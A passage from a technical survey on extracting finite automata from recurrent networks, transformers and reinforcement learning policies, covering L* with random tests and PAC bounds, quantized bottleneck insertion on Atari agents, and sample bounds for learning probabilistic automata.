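$$(1-\varepsilon)^{r_i} \le e^{-\varepsilon r_i} \le 2^{-i}\delta.$$

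By the union bound, the probability that any bad proposal passes is at most the sum of these terms, $\delta/2 + \delta/4 + \delta/8 + \dots = \delta$. So if L* stops, its machine has error at most $\varepsilon$ on $D$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The term $i \ln 2$ accounts for the repeated attempts. With a fixed 300 tests per proposal, each bad machine would have less than a 5% chance of passing, but over ten proposals these chances could add up to nearly 50%.

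The analyst must draw new tests for every proposal, but needs no access to the agent's weights or memory and no assumption about the shape of $D$. However, $\varepsilon$ measures errors only on $D$. If $D$ is uniform over histories of length four, the two-state proposal for the three-key agent is wrong on 2.5% of them, and its chance of passing 369 tests is about 1 in 10,000. If $D$ instead consists of four-cell corridors in which each cell holds a key with probability 0.2 and a door with probability 0.2, the proposal's error is $2 \times 0.2^4 = 0.32\%$, and it passes with probability 31%. Accepting it is consistent with the guarantee, since 0.32% is below $\varepsilon$, but the proposal would be wrong in every episode in a building where two keys always come before two doors.

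### When no finite automaton matches

For the agent that can carry any number of keys, L* with a perfect equivalence oracle would never stop, because every automaton it proposes has a counterexample. With random tests of limited length, L* must stop, because there are finitely many histories within that limit and none can be a counterexample twice. An automaton needs 51 states to match this agent on every history of up to 100 observations. A network with less regular behaviour may need far more.

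Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore put limits on the algorithm. Their bounded L* stops when the proposal has too many states or a membership query becomes too long, and returns the last proposal. That machine has usually just failed a test, so the PAC guarantee does not cover it, but the failed test still carries information. Suppose it disagreed with the agent on $k$ of $r$ random histories. Then some set of $r-k$ tests all agreed. There are $\binom{r}{k}$ such sets, and if the true error were above $\varepsilon'$, each would agree throughout with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon'(r-k)}$. Setting the product of the two equal to $\delta$ gives the error level that Mayr uses:

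$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1}{r-k}\left(\ln\binom{r}{k} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For three disagreements in 993 tests and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 2.2%. The formula is cautious, and an exact binomial calculation gives 0.8%.

Mayr tried the method on recurrent networks that classify strings. One network had learned its language badly, with an error of 43%. Twenty runs on it, with a limit of ten states and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, all hit the limit. Together they produced six different automata with 11 to 13 states, each of which disagreed with the network on less than 5% of random test strings. Runs on a second network for the same language, this time with a limit on query length, produced 11 different automata with 4 to 27 states, all with errors above 5%. Each network stayed the same across its runs, so the differences came from the random tests. A single run is therefore weak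 evidence of how many states such a network has.

Another of Mayr's networks classified sessions in an online shop as valid or invalid. Its one mistake in 16,000 test sequences was to accept a session in which the customer emptied the shopping cart and then bought its contents. Most of the extracted automata rejected that session, so using them to check whether the network allows purchases from an empty cart would have given the wrong answer.

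### Why choosing the histories helps

The PAC guarantee itself does not require membership queries. Suppose an agent with three observations and three actions has at most ten states. There are at most $30^{30}$ Mealy machines of that size, so by the same union bound, about 10,500 random episodes are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, every such machine that errs on more than 1% of episodes. An analyst with a log of that many episodes would only have to find a ten-state machine that fits them all.

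Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-hard to find the smallest automaton that fits a given set of labelled strings. Pitt and Warmuth showed in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee an automaton whose size is polynomial in the size of the smallest. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata from Confidence Oracles* (2023) cites both results and a more damaging one by Kearns and Valiant (1994), who proved that an efficient algorithm for learning finite automata from random examples could also break cryptographic systems such as RSA. This holds even if the learner may return another kind of predictor instead of an automaton, or only has to do slightly better than guessing.

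L* with random tests avoids this obstacle because it chooses its own histories. To check whether k and kk lead to the same state, it runs the same test after both, whereas a log may never contain the same continuation after both. The hardness results are for worst-case automata and distributions, though, so they don't imply that state merging fails on ordinary logs.

### Recurrent networks

Random tests often miss rare counterexamples. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018, extended in 2024) searches for them using the network's internal state. Its membership queries need only black-box access, but its equivalence queries require reading the network's memory vector after each symbol.

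The method divides the space of memory vectors into regions and treats each region as a state, which gives a second, rougher automaton. It then explores this automaton and the L* proposal in parallel. If their outputs differ on some history, at least one is wrong, and running the network on that history shows which. If the proposal is wrong, L* gets the history as a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, one of its regions contains two memory vectors that lead to different behaviour, and a support vector machine (a standard method for drawing a boundary between groups of points) splits that region in two. The method accepts the proposal when the two automata give the same outputs, though this doesn't prove that either matches the network.

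Weiss and colleagues generated 30 random automata and trained six networks on each. Half the networks were LSTMs and half were GRUs, two common kinds of recurrent network, with 50, 100 or 500 memory units in each layer. They limited each extraction to 30 seconds. They compared the results with two methods that fix the regions in advance: k-means clustering, which groups memory vectors, and quantisation, which splits every memory unit at zero and was allowed 500 seconds. The table shows some of the results for three-letter alphabets. Each row is an average over ten networks, and agreement is measured against the network on random strings of length 100. Coverage is the share of those strings that the quantised automaton could follow to the end.

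| Network | States in target | Network's accuracy | States, L* | Agreement, L* | Agreement, k-means | States, quantisation | Coverage, quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 units | 5 | 100% | 10.8 | 100% | 85% | 16,868 | 100% |
| LSTM, 500 units | 5 | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | 86% | 60,295 | 42% |
| LSTM, 50 units | 10 | 91% | 67.8 | 88% | 65% | 77,538 | 44% |
| LSTM, 500 units | 10 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 89% | 64,720 | 0% |
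| GRU, 50 units | 10 | 94% | 76.2 | 92% | 84% | 100,417 | 27% |
| GRU, 500 units | 10 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% | 99% | 82,378 | 0% |

L* is affected mainly by how regular the network's behaviour is, and hardly at all by the number of memory units. L* never proposes more states than the smallest automaton for the network has, so the 10.8 states in the first row mean that some of those networks had not learned exactly the five-state target, despite their test scores. The automata extracted from the networks with 91% and 94% accuracy were about seven times the size of their targets. The 2017 version of *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* reports an extreme case in which L*, after 178 seconds, proposed a 134-state automaton that was hardly better than chance on the training data.

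When Weiss and colleagues raised the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds for a set of badly trained networks, accuracy rose only slightly. An equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, but rebuilding the observation table after one counterexample could take more than five minutes.

The method also depends on two precautions against stopping too early. Its first split divides the memory space along ten dimensions at once, and it tries 100 short random strings before accepting a proposal. Without them, the method accepted most first proposals, and agreement for the 500-unit LSTMs with ten-state targets fell from 100% to about 55%.

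Random tests alone did well on simple languages, including the Tomita languages, the seven sets of binary strings that Blair and Pollack used. They failed on strings of letters and balanced parentheses, a language that no finite automaton matches but that larger automata can approximate to greater nesting depths. Given 400 seconds, the search through the memory found counterexamples such as (()) and ((())), most of them within ten seconds, and reached depth eight on both an LSTM and a GRU. The random search took 231.5 seconds to find its third counterexample for the LSTM and got no further than depth three. Uniformly random strings almost never contain nested, balanced parentheses, so a PAC guarantee for such strings would have held for the shallow automaton but would have been of little use to anyone interested in nesting.

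Wickramasinghe and colleagues replace the support vector machine with something simpler. If the memory vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$ should not share a region, they split it with the hyperplane halfway between them:

$$(h_2 - h_1)\cdot\left(x - \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2}\right) = 0.$$

The experiments covered 27 languages, with a 16-unit LSTM and a 16-unit GRU trained on each, and each extraction had a ten-second limit. The automaton agreed with the network on every test string for 25 of the LSTMs and 23 of the GRUs. The binary tests covered all strings of up to 15 symbols. The hyperplane version made its last correction sooner than the version with support vector machines for 23 of the 27 LSTMs and 20 of the 27 GRUs. The worst result was for the language of strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. An automaton for this language needs 32 states to track the last five symbols. The LSTM had learned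 the language almost perfectly, but L* had reached only 28 states when time ran out, and the automaton agreed with the network on 68% of strings.

### Transformers

A transformer processes the whole history together instead of updating a memory vector after each symbol, so it is less obvious what to divide into regions. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to that network. For languages that the transformer had learned perfectly, the extracted automaton agreed with it on every test string. For four languages that the transformer had largely failed to learn, the two agreed on between 69% and 76% of test strings.

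On the harder languages, the automata had around 30 states, although the languages need fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformer memorises sequences instead of learning the pattern. They may be right, but an automaton that disagrees with the transformer on at least a quarter of strings is weak evidence of what the transformer learned, and some of the extra states may come from errors in imitating it.

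Adriaensen and Maene (2024) argue in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* that the intermediate network is unnecessary. They use the transformer's activations just before its output layer as the memory vector. Their single-layer transformers learned from 10,000 strings of 32 symbols. On six of seven languages, 17 of 18 extractions returned exactly the target machine, in at most 0.3 seconds. The seventh language was Parity, the set of strings with an odd number of 1s. Two states are enough to recognize it, but the transformers got it right only on strings shorter than those in training.

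An extraction can return the target machine even when the network doesn't match it. For one of the six languages, parentheses nested at most two deep, all three extractions returned the target. But on test strings of 100 symbols, the transformers agreed with the machine only up to about the 45th symbol on average, so more than half of the strings must contain a disagreement. The search for counterexamples started with short histories and stopped before it reached any on which the transformer fails.

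### What reinforcement learning agents add

All these networks learned to classify strings, and any string over the alphabet was a valid query. In an agent's environment, however, most histories cannot occur. Of the 21 histories in the observation table of the key-and-door agent, only e, ee and ek can occur in the slippery corridor, where the cells come in the order e, k, e, d. To query the agent on the other 18, an analyst has to feed observations directly to the policy or build new corridors.

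The agent's answers may also be meaningless. If an agent never saw two keys in a row during training, its action after kk depends on how the network extrapolates, and L* will add states to reproduce that action. Drawing the random tests from real episodes keeps such histories from counting toward $\varepsilon$, but L* can still include them in the observation table. The analyst could leave the action unspecified for impossible histories, but this requires a model of the environment, and finding the smallest machine that fits a table with unspecified entries is again NP-hard.

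Every membership query starts from the empty history, so the analyst must be able to reset the agent's memory, which is easy for a network on the analyst's own computer but harder for a deployed agent that keeps notes from one episode to the next. Rivest and Schapire showed in 1989 how to learn without a reset by using a homing sequence, a series of observations after which the analyst can tell the current state from the agent's responses. A single door is enough for the key-and-door agent, which has no key afterwards whether it opened the door or walked past, while the three-key agent needs three doors.

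Random actions cause more trouble, because L* treats every answer as final and one wrong cell can look like a new state. Suppose the key-and-door agent updates its memory correctly but picks the action in its table only 90% of the time. If the analyst queries each of the 21 cells once, all of them are right with probability $0.9^{21}$, or 11%. Querying each cell nine times and taking the majority answer raises this to about 98%, but takes 189 queries. A majority vote doesn't help if the agent is meant to choose between two actions with equal probability. The cells must then hold probabilities, as in the query algorithms for probabilistic automata.

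Robots raise all of these problems at once. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, learn a Mealy machine with random transitions and actions from recorded robot movements. They cluster the camera images and joint positions into symbols, train a recurrent network to summarise each history as a vector, and count two histories as the same state if their vectors are similar enough. The machine plans the phases of a task, and a second network corrects its movements. The combined policy outperformed large end-to-end models by up to 27% when training data was scarce. But this version of L* answers membership queries from the recordings, so it can't learn what happens after a history that nobody recorded, and the original's guarantees no longer apply.

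## Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network's memory

Black-box methods have to infer an agent's memory states from its actions, but an analyst with the network's weights can read the memory vector directly after every step. Weiss and colleagues used that vector only to search for counterexamples to the candidate automata that L* produced. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) builds the automaton from the vector itself. Its method, quantized bottleneck insertion, alters the network so that its memory can take only finitely many values, then records which value follows which.

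### How quantized bottleneck insertion works

The method starts from a trained recurrent policy. At each step the network turns the observation into a vector of features $f_t$, uses the features to update its memory $h_t$, and chooses an action from the memory alone:

$$h_t = \delta(f_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(h_t).$$

Because the action depends only on the memory state that the network has just entered, the automaton will be a Moore machine.

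Koul and colleagues first ran the policy and recorded its features and memory vectors. In Atari games, they let it play normally for a random number of steps and then made it act at random 30% of the time, so that the recordings covered more situations.

They then train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the memory vectors. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and learns to reconstruct the input from that code. Here each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1. With an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$, the output is

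$$b(x) = D(\text{quantize}(E(x))).$$

The last layer of the encoder uses the function $\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$. Its slope at zero is $1.5 - 1.5 = 0$, while the more usual $\tanh$ has a slope of 1 there. This flat stretch makes it easier for a unit to output 0. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it would block the gradient during training. Koul and colleagues therefore compute the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, a common technique called the straight-through estimator.

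Next, Koul and colleagues insert both autoencoders into the policy, one where the features enter the recurrent part of the network and the other where the memory feeds back into it. The autoencoders introduce small reconstruction errors, and where these hurt performance, the altered network is fine-tuned on the recorded runs. It is trained to match the original network's probability distribution over actions, which made training more stable than matching only the chosen action.

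Finally, Koul and colleagues run the altered network and record each memory code, the observation code that came next, the new memory code and the action. If $p$ memory codes and $q$ observation codes occur, these records form a transition table with $p \times q$ entries. A memory code of 64 units could take $3^{64}$ values, about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$, but at most a few thousand occur in the runs. A standard algorithm then merges states to get the smallest machine that fits the table. They also merge observation codes that have the same effect in every state.

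The observation autoencoder serves as an abstraction map, so nobody has to write predicates or pick features by hand. But its symbols have no names, so someone has to look at the frames that map to a symbol to guess what it stands for.

### Tasks with known answers

To check the method, Koul and colleagues built three environments for which they knew the smallest correct machine. In each, a hidden mode takes one of four values, and the agent earns its reward only if it picks the matching action at every step. In Amnesia, the current observation always reveals the mode, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed schedule that the agent can follow by counting steps. In Tracker, an observation reveals the mode only when it changes, and the agent has to remember it and count the steps until the next change.

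Each environment had four extractions with different code lengths.

| Environment | States before minimisation | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 6–7 | 4 | 4 |
| Blind | 12–13 | 10 | 1 |
| Tracker | 23–91 | 10, once 50 | 4 |

The range for Blind leaves out one published count, which must be a misprint because it shows minimisation raising the number of states from 5 to 10. Eleven of the twelve extractions returned exactly the known machine. The exception was Tracker with the shortest codes, where the altered network was right 98% of the time and the minimised machine had 50 states instead of 10.

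The Tomita languages, with "accept" and "reject" as the two actions, gave a similar result. Eleven of 14 extractions returned the known machine, in one case by merging 316 states into four. For that same language, extraction with a shorter memory code gave a machine with 115 states. The original network had made no mistakes on the test strings, but with the bottleneck added it was right on only 96% of them, so the extra states probably came from the bottleneck. For another language, the network itself was slightly wrong, and the extracted machines had 11 and 12 states instead of three. An error rate of a few percent can evidently multiply the number of states, as it did when L* learned from badly trained networks.

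### Six Atari games

Nobody knew in advance what the machines for Atari games would look like. The networks took 80 by 80 pixel greyscale images as input and had 32 memory units. Koul and colleagues again used four combinations of code lengths for each game, and the table gives the range across them.

| Game | Original score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before and after minimisation | Observations before and after |
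|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 → 3–4 | 371–374 → 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 → 24–33 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 → 13–14 | 1,167–2,605 → 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 → 8–11 | 1,514–1,874 → 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 → 6–12 | 1,457–1,921 → 27–35 |

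Minimisation itself never changed a score. The smallest Pong machine, from one of the four settings, plays perfectly with three memory states and ten observations.

The altered networks lost much of their score in Breakout and Space Invaders because the autoencoders reconstructed some rare situations badly. After clearing the first board in Breakout, a player has to press the fire button to continue. The original network presses it, but the altered one doesn't, so the game times out. Such moments are a tiny share of the recordings, so reconstructing them badly adds little to the average error that the autoencoder is trained to minimise.

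In the three-state Pong machine, each state stands for one action, and a given observation always leads to the same state, whatever the previous state was. The action therefore depends only on the current frame, as in Amnesia. In Bowling and Freeway, as in Blind, every frame got the same code, so the altered network can't be using the image, yet it still scores the same as the original. The Freeway policy moves up at every step. The Bowling policy plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice by watching the game. Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing use both memory and observations.

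The evidence for Bowling is stronger than for Pong because of how the minimiser treats empty entries in the table. It can merge two states with the same action unless some observation leads from them to states that must stay separate, and an empty entry never prevents a merge. For example, suppose a recurrent network behaves exactly like the two-state key-and-door agent and is recorded only in the corridor e, k, e, d, without slips. Suppose also that its memory has one code at the start and a new one after each of the four steps. The table then has five states and three observations, and the run fills four of its 15 entries. The "walk" states before and after the key don't conflict, because the run fills only the key entry for the first and only the door entry for the second. The minimiser merges them, along with the start, into a state from which e leads to "walk", k to "take" and d to "open".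 The finished machine has three states, one per action, and appears to need no memory, even though the network would walk past a door that came before any key.

The smallest Pong machine has the same shape. Its underlying table has 373 × 372 entries, almost 139,000. With about as many observation codes as states, most codes probably occurred in only one state, leaving nearly all the entries empty. If so, the machine shows that the frame was enough to determine the action in the recorded games, but not what the network would do with the same frame and a different memory.

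### Why the smallest machine may not be the most readable

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) criticises minimisation on different grounds, for merging situations that mean different things to a person. In the paper's smallest machine for Ms. Pac-Man, the observations that lead out of one state include a frame from early in the game, one from near the end, one with a ghost right next to Pac-Man and one with no ghost nearby. The merger is logically correct, but nobody can say what the state represents.

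They therefore keep the full machine and simplify only the drawing. An unbranched chain of states becomes a single arrow labelled with its length. A loop that the policy goes round only once per visit becomes part of such a chain, and parallel arrows between two states become one. A person also marks the stretches at the beginning and end of a game when actions have no effect. The remaining states are the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

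To find out what a decision depends on, Danesh and colleagues take two observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ that lead down different branches and look at each unit of the observation code that differs between them. Let $f$ be the value of that unit before rounding. Their tool adapts integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient of $f$ along a straight line from $o_2$ to $o_1$, and gives each pixel $i$ a share $S_i$ of the difference:

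$$\sum_i S_i(o_1, o_2) = f(o_1) - f(o_2).$$

Averaging the size of these shares over all the differing units gives a map of the pixels that separate the two branches.

The last step, functional pruning, tests whether decisions affect the score. It removes the branches at a decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and redirects the machine to the most used branch. A branch stays removed if the score remains within a set tolerance. Unlike simplifying the drawing, this changes what the machine does. The table shows the results for the smaller of two bottleneck sizes.

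| Task | States in full machine | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States in smallest machine | Decision points in smallest machine | Score: full, pruned, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 500, 500, 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 3 | −77, −81, −80 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 | 41 | 180, 172, 165 |
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 21, 21, 21 |
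| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 60, 60, 60 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 404, 404, 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 21 | 21 | 3,060, 3,060, 3,060 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 2,580, 2,580, 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 1,820, 1,820, 1,820 |

Boxing is the clearest case for preferring the larger machine. None of the larger machine's 1,274 states branch, so the whole policy is one fixed sequence of moves. The smallest machine has 19 states, but every one branches, and it needs 109 observation symbols. Someone studying it would wrongly conclude that the policy constantly reacts to the screen.

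With the larger bottlenecks, the simplified diagram for Pong had one decision point, which the policy reached once per round before entering one of three loops. Danesh and colleagues compared two frames at that point and found them almost identical. The attention map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, but a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds caused the branching. After pruning removed all but one loop, the policy still won 21 to 0. Someone who saw only the attention map might well have concluded that the network was tracking the ball.

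All seven Atari policies could be pruned to a fixed sequence of actions without losing any points. So could policies from a stronger training algorithm, R2D2, including one that scored over 380,000 in Seaquest. The games were deterministic, meaning the same actions always produce the same frames, so some fixed sequence can do as well as any policy. Danesh and colleagues point out that a network doesn't have to learn such a sequence, and most of theirs did branch on their observations. Pruning showed that the score didn't depend on these branches, but it doesn't show that the agent's actions don't depend on the screen, and a pruned machine describes the agent less accurately than the full one. Determinism also explains how Pong can look like a policy without memory in one paper and a policy without observations in the other, because when every game runs the same way, either the frame or the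 time step is enough to determine the action.

Observations mattered in the three control tasks, which involve chance. The pruned CartPole machine pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until a combination of velocity and angle switches it back to left. The Acrobot machine pushes one way until the lower link can't swing any higher, then reverses, which builds momentum. The Lunar Lander machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points, and Danesh and colleagues could explain only some of them, such as an early choice of thruster that depends on the craft's velocity. In randomised Atari games the method mostly failed, because different episodes passed through largely separate sets of states. The quantisation may be the cause, or the networks may store many fixed sequences and follow whichever is closest to their observations, in which case no small machine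 exists.

### What is exact and what is only measured

The altered network is a finite automaton in the strict sense. Its next memory code depends only on the current memory code and the observation code, and with $B$ memory units it has at most $3^B$ states. How closely it matches the original network has to be measured. Koul and colleagues report reconstruction quality and scores, but two policies can have equal scores while choosing different actions. The theorems on noisy memory would help only if the network tolerated errors as large as the autoencoder's.

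The extracted table is also less complete than the altered network. It has no entry for a combination of state and observation that never came up in the runs, though minimisation may supply one from a merged state rather than from the network. That might be why the smallest Lunar Lander machine did worse than the full one. The gap was wider with the larger bottlenecks, at 147 points against 205. No such gap could appear in the deterministic games, because their test episodes repeat the recorded ones.

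White-box access makes it possible to fill in the missing transitions. In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) set the network's memory to a representative value for each state, then run the network for one step on each possible observation. L* can't set the memory directly, so it first has to find a history that leads to the state. As with L*, the transitions for state-observation pairs that never occur in the environment only show how the network extrapolates.

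### Later versions and a comparison with L*

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) put bottleneck insertion inside a loop. They extract a controller and check it against a known model of the environment. If it fails, they look at the critical states. Where the controller's choices there are close to random, they train the network further. Otherwise they lengthen the memory code and extract again. On mazes and grids small enough for a near-exact solver, the controllers' costs were about 1% to 10% above the solver's. On a grid of 625 cells, which the solvers couldn't handle, a controller with 16 memory states reached the goal at an expected cost of 35, compared with 531 for one whose memory structure they had designed by hand.

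*Program Machine Policy* (2023) applies the technique to a network that decides which of several readable programs to run next. The code length determines how simple the diagram is and how much performance is lost.

Other researchers have replaced the autoencoder. Galesloot and colleagues compared an autoencoder trained after the policy, an autoencoder trained together with it, and k-means clustering of the memory vectors. Clustering gave the best results overall, though they consider how best to extract a finite machine an open problem. Hudák and colleagues have their surrogate network choose directly among a fixed number of memory states, which avoids the $3^B$ codes. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) groups memory vectors that lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other and merges the groups until the machine is deterministic. If a contradiction appears, the method halves $\varepsilon$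 and starts again. The machine's graph stopped changing after enough runs, but transitions that never occurred remain undefined here too.

How the network was trained also matters. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) found that extraction became easier if training continued after the network had learned its language perfectly, because the extra training compressed the memory space. This is consistent with Blair and Pollack's network N4, whose state count fell from thousands to four with more training.

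The largest comparison with L* appears to favor reading the memory. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, trained 3,600 recurrent networks on Tomita languages and balanced brackets, and extracted automata both by clustering memory vectors and by L*. When the networks had learned a Tomita language well, both methods were about equally accurate. But for one language with a four-state automaton, L* sometimes returned more than 200 states, while clustering mostly returned fewer than ten. On partly trained networks and on brackets, L*'s results varied much more from one network to the next, and some of its automata were no more accurate than guessing.

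This is weaker evidence about black-box access than it looks, because the L* that Dave and colleagues used, following Weiss and colleagues, also read the network's memory. Clustering also fixes the maximum number of states in advance, and they tried five values for each network and kept the automaton that did best on validation strings. They measured accuracy against the language, not against the network, so an automaton that reproduces the network's mistakes scores worse than one that smooths over them. L* can't return more states than the network needs, so its 200 states reflect real irregularities in the network's answers. The ten-state automaton is a better description of the language, but the 200-state one may match the network's behavior more closely.

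## How many episodes a probabilistic automaton needs to be accurate

If an agent or its environment behaves randomly, the automaton must match a probability distribution over traces, and no finite log determines that distribution exactly. The weakest guarantees hold only with unlimited data. PAC bounds give a number of episodes after which the error is probably small. Other results limit the error on every trace, but this can mean very little for long episodes, even though it sounds like the strongest guarantee.

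### Identification in the limit

Carrasco and Oncina's algorithms identify the structure of a PDFA in the limit, meaning that their guess is eventually right and never changes again (Gold's criterion). De la Higuera and Thollard later showed that the transition probabilities can also be identified in the limit, provided they are rational numbers. Neither result bounds the number of episodes needed. Clark and Thollard remark in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata* (2004) that researchers generally consider such results less useful in practice than PAC bounds.

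A probabilistic automaton can need a very large number of episodes to be accurate. *Learning Stochastic Finite Automata* (2004) proves that a polynomial amount of data is not enough for identification. Rare states are one obstacle. Suppose an agent tosses a coin 30 times and behaves unusually only after 30 heads. Its automaton needs 61 states, one at the start and two after each toss, but only about one episode in a billion reaches the state with the unusual behavior.

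_L*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes_ (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) extends L* to systems with random outputs. A query returns the probability distribution over the next output after a chosen history. In the paper's example, pressing the button on a faulty coffee machine after inserting a coin produces coffee 80% of the time and resets the machine the other 20%. Each cell of the observation table holds one of these distributions, and the algorithm treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same output and their rows are equal. If every answer is exact, including the answers to equivalence queries, the algorithm stops with the smallest correct model.

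An analyst who can see a policy network's output can read its action probabilities exactly. But the network usually gives slightly different probabilities after every history, so nearly every history would become a new state. An analyst who sees only actions has to estimate the probabilities from repeated runs. Tappler and colleagues' second algorithm is for this case and converges to the right model in the limit. In their experiments, it produced more accurate models than IOAlergia from about the same amount of data. That is a good reason to choose which histories to sample where possible, but the experiments don't establish how many runs a new agent needs.

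### PAC bounds for PDFAs

A PAC bound requires a measure of error. Let $D(s)$ be the true probability of a complete trace $s$ and $H(s)$ the probability that the learned automaton gives it. The literature uses three distances:

$$KL = \sum_s D(s)\log\frac{D(s)}{H(s)}, \qquad L_1 = \sum_s |D(s)-H(s)|, \qquad L_\infty = \max_s |D(s)-H(s)|.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $KL$, is the most demanding, and becomes infinite if the automaton gives probability zero to a trace that can occur. The variation distance, $L_1$, is probably the most useful for safety questions. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, the automaton's probability for any set of traces, such as all complete episodes in which the agent opens a door without a key, is off by at most $\varepsilon/2$. $L_\infty$ limits only the error on each individual trace.

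In the 1990s, Ron, Singer and Tishby gave the first PAC result, for PDFAs without loops. Clark and Thollard extended it to PDFAs with loops, measuring error by KL divergence. In *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata in terms of Variation Distance*, Palmer and Goldberg (2007) simplified the algorithm and measured error by $L_1$ distance instead.

All three results depend on how distinguishable the states are. Let $D_q(s)$ be the probability that the rest of an episode, starting from state $q$, is exactly $s$. A PDFA is $\mu$-distinguishable if every two states $q_1$ and $q_2$ satisfy

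$$\max_s |D_{q_1}(s) - D_{q_2}(s)| \ge \mu.$$

In the slippery corridor, $\mu$ is 0.729. The two closest states are the start and the first empty cell. The continuation k/take, e/walk, d/open has probability 0.729 from the first empty cell and 0 from the start.

Palmer and Goldberg's algorithm is a cautious form of state merging. The analyst supplies an upper limit $n$ on the number of states, the alphabet $\Sigma$ and a lower limit on $\mu$.

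1. The graph begins with only the starting state. Every symbol that has no arrow out of an accepted state yet defines a candidate state.
2. The algorithm follows each episode through the graph until the episode leaves it, and stores the remainder of the episode at the candidate it has reached.
3. It picks the candidate with the most remainders, and stops if there are fewer than $m_0$.
4. Otherwise it compares how often each remainder occurs at the candidate and at every accepted state. If the largest difference from some accepted state is at most $\mu/2$, it draws an arrow to that state. If not, the candidate becomes a new state. It then returns to step 2.

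Alergia will compare nodes that only a handful of episodes reach, whereas here the threshold $m_0$ rules this out. It is large enough that, with high probability, every observed frequency is within $\mu/4$ of the true one. Two samples from the same state then differ by less than $\mu/2$, and two samples from different states by more. The values in the proof are

$$m_0 = \left(\frac{16}{\mu}\right)^2\left(\ln\frac{16}{\delta'\mu} + \ln(n|\Sigma|) + n|\Sigma|\right),$$

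$$N = \max\left(\frac{8n^2|\Sigma|^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2^{n|\Sigma|}\,n|\Sigma|}{\delta'},\ \frac{4m_0\,n|\Sigma|}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes and $\delta'$ the allowed chance of getting the structure wrong. The factor $1/\mu^2$ arises because errors in observed frequencies shrink only with the square root of the sample size. The factor $n|\Sigma|/\varepsilon$ allows for states that few episodes reach, since these must also collect $m_0$ remainders. The bare $n|\Sigma|$ in $m_0$ covers all the $2^{n|\Sigma|}$ partial graphs that the algorithm might have built on the way.

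For the corridor, $n = 5$ and $|\Sigma| = 3$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta' = 0.05$, $m_0$ is about 11,500 and $N$ is about 6.9 million. Alergia found the same five states using only the expected counts from 1,000 episodes. A second stage then estimates the transition probabilities, and the sample size proven sufficient for it in this example is about $7 \times 10^{17}$. These bounds show which properties of the agent make learning hard, but they are too large to be useful for deciding how many episodes to record.

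The algorithm can also omit any state reached in less than a fraction $\varepsilon/(2n|\Sigma|)$ of episodes and still meet the guarantee. In the corridor, this threshold is one episode in 300. Omitting such states hardly changes $L_1$, but an analyst might be looking for behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 episodes.

With $KL$, a learner can't ignore rare states. Palmer and Goldberg consider a system that nearly always emits the symbol a, but with a tiny probability $\zeta$ emits b, then a run of a's, then b. If the sample contains no long traces, the learner can't estimate how long the runs are. This adds at most $2\zeta$ to the error in $L_1$, but the error in $KL$ can be arbitrarily large. Clark and Thollard therefore also need a limit $L$ on the expected number of symbols remaining from any state, and their sample size grows with at least the fifth power of $L$.

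### Two states that differ by 0.01

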